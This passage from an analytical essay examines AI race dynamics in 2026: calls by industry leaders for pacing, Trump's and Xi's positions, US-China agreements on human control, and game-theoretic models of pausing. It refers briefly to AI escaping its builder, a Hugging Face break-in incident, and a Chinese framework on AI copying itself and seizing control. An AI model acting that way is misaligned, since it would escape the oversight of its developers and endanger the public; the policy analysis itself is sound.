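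Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has also expressed doubts about control. In an essay published on 22 November, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang urged AI researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy. Three months earlier Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Zuckerberg's advice assumes that people can keep control of the AI, which Wang doubts.

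### Whether pacing would protect the leaders

Many critics see the calls for pacing as self-serving. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry should not police itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists further complaints about the July statement, including that it was naive about China and that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

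Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This wording gives the critics some support, since newcomers could reasonably read it as protecting the advantage of established companies.

Whether pacing protects the leading companies depends on the rules. A limit on how fast anyone may advance beyond the current frontier disadvantages the leader most, because followers can catch up while the leader waits, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. A requirement for expensive audits burdens small firms most. An agreement among the largest companies to keep their current ranking and slow down together would be close to a cartel, even if it also made AI safer.

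A company trying to protect itself would not ask for some of Amodei's other proposals. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Conitzer questions the suspicion that the warnings are advertising. He wonders whether any company would market a product by explaining how much damage it can do, and his impression is that many of the employees who warn of the danger are sincere.

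Karpf's argument does not depend on anyone being insincere, though. The leader of a race has an interest in how the rules are written, whatever it believes about the danger. That is a good reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, but it does not justify leaving the race as it is.

The complaint that companies could simply stop is partly right. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop for days or weeks and survive. Whether it could stop for longer depends on whether its competitors would follow. In the models of AI races, a company that is level with its competitors and stops alone mostly gives them the lead.

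### Washington

Donald Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown in the days after Amodei's essay. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The Associated Press reported that he also told reporters that fears of AI destroying humanity were a "hoax". Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

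In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said the American lead over China was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", well above most of the estimates given earlier. With a lead that long, the United States could pause for several months to work on safety and still be ahead. Trump drew the opposite conclusion: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The fictional executives in *AI 2027* reason the same way when they ask why they should stop while they are winning.

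On 29 September the heads of the leading companies came to the White House to sign the safety accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page accord mentions possible future laws but leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

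Trump's tone softened in November. He told Reuters early that month that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to be careful". In the same remarks, which VOA quotes, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His softer tone had not led to limits on how fast anyone developed AI.

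Some members of Congress wanted much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Beijing

Xi has spoken about control more directly than Trump has. At the White House in September, he said the US and China should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. In November, he told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

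Chinese officials have also described the danger. In September 2024 a committee that sets technical standards for the government published a safety framework that mentions AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to take control from people. Yudkowsky and Soares have much the same worry, though the framework treats it as one future risk among many.

None of this proves that Beijing would accept limits. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, so it has a reason to talk about safety whether or not it is afraid. Trump made this point when he said that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress. Beijing also reacted badly to Amodei's call, partly because he wants to deny China advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese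 AI and preserve American dominance (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

China's spending is better evidence. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, mainly aims to get factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI, with a target of 70% adoption in key areas by 2027. This fits Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In the United States, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress recommended in 2024 that the country start a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

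Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. Premise 2 of the replacement argument is that a rival will build the AI, whether or not its government has decided to. A Chinese company could build it by following American companies closely while Beijing concentrated on factories, though it would take longer if the American companies slowed down.

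### What the two governments have agreed

At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Both governments announced the agreement, in a White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and had "no illusions" about their differences.

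When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement. The agreement resembles one from 2024 between Xi and Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises address the real danger of armies handing decisions to machines, but an AI that had escaped its builder would not need anyone to give it that authority before it acted.

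None of these agreements limits how fast either side may develop AI or lets either inspect the other's data centres. But they could make restraint easier later, because a channel for reporting incidents gives the more worried side a way to show its rival good evidence that AI is hard to control. An American report of another incident like the one involving Hugging Face might persuade Chinese officials more than an essay by the head of an American company.

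### Pauses, offers and continued racing

The conduct of companies and governments falls into three groups, each of which at least one of the formal models predicts:

| Conduct | Examples | Models that predict it |
|---|---|---|
| stopping alone | OpenAI's pauses | Fudenberg and Koh, and Roussel and colleagues, for a leader that sees a high risk |
| offering to slow down if others do | the July statement, Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for pacing | Papenhausen's stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman's |
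| carrying on | new products, stronger internal models, Trump's refusal to brake | Tan's, and the others when risk or trust is low |

OpenAI's pauses only loosely match the first group of models, in which a leader slows down for long enough to change the danger from the race. OpenAI stopped for days or weeks to deal with problems of its own. Its pauses better match the variant of Tan's model in which an escape harms the builder more than it harms the rival. In that variant, even a developer that ignores the shared loss will stop to avoid its private loss.

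Companies' offers to slow down are weak evidence of whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In both games, each side does better if the other holds back, so each has a reason to praise restraint. The difference would show only after a company had verified that its rivals were slowing down. It would then slow down too in a stag hunt, but use the opportunity to get ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. No company has yet slowed down openly for long enough to test how the others would respond. Evaluators with full access would make that test possible.

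Tan expects developers to carry on even when they think they will be worse off for it, and Coxon's description of his former colleagues fits that closely. But players in a stag hunt also race when they expect each other to, and the July signatories gave that expectation as their reason. The two explanations lead to different advice, because better verification would help players in a stag hunt but do little for the developers Tan describes.

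After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its training and Amodei changed his mind about speed, although Tan had argued that smaller disasters would not slow the race. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the break-in "a warning shot to us all." Amodei took the incident mainly as evidence that AI was hard to control, and even in Tan's model, such evidence makes developers more cautious.

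Trump's conduct is weak evidence of whether people who accept the danger hold back, because he did not accept it for most of this period. In every model, a leader who thinks the danger is low enough keeps racing. Chinese developers' conduct is also hard to interpret. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a follower races until it catches up, however dangerous it thinks the technology is, so until China catches up, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it fears losing control of AI.
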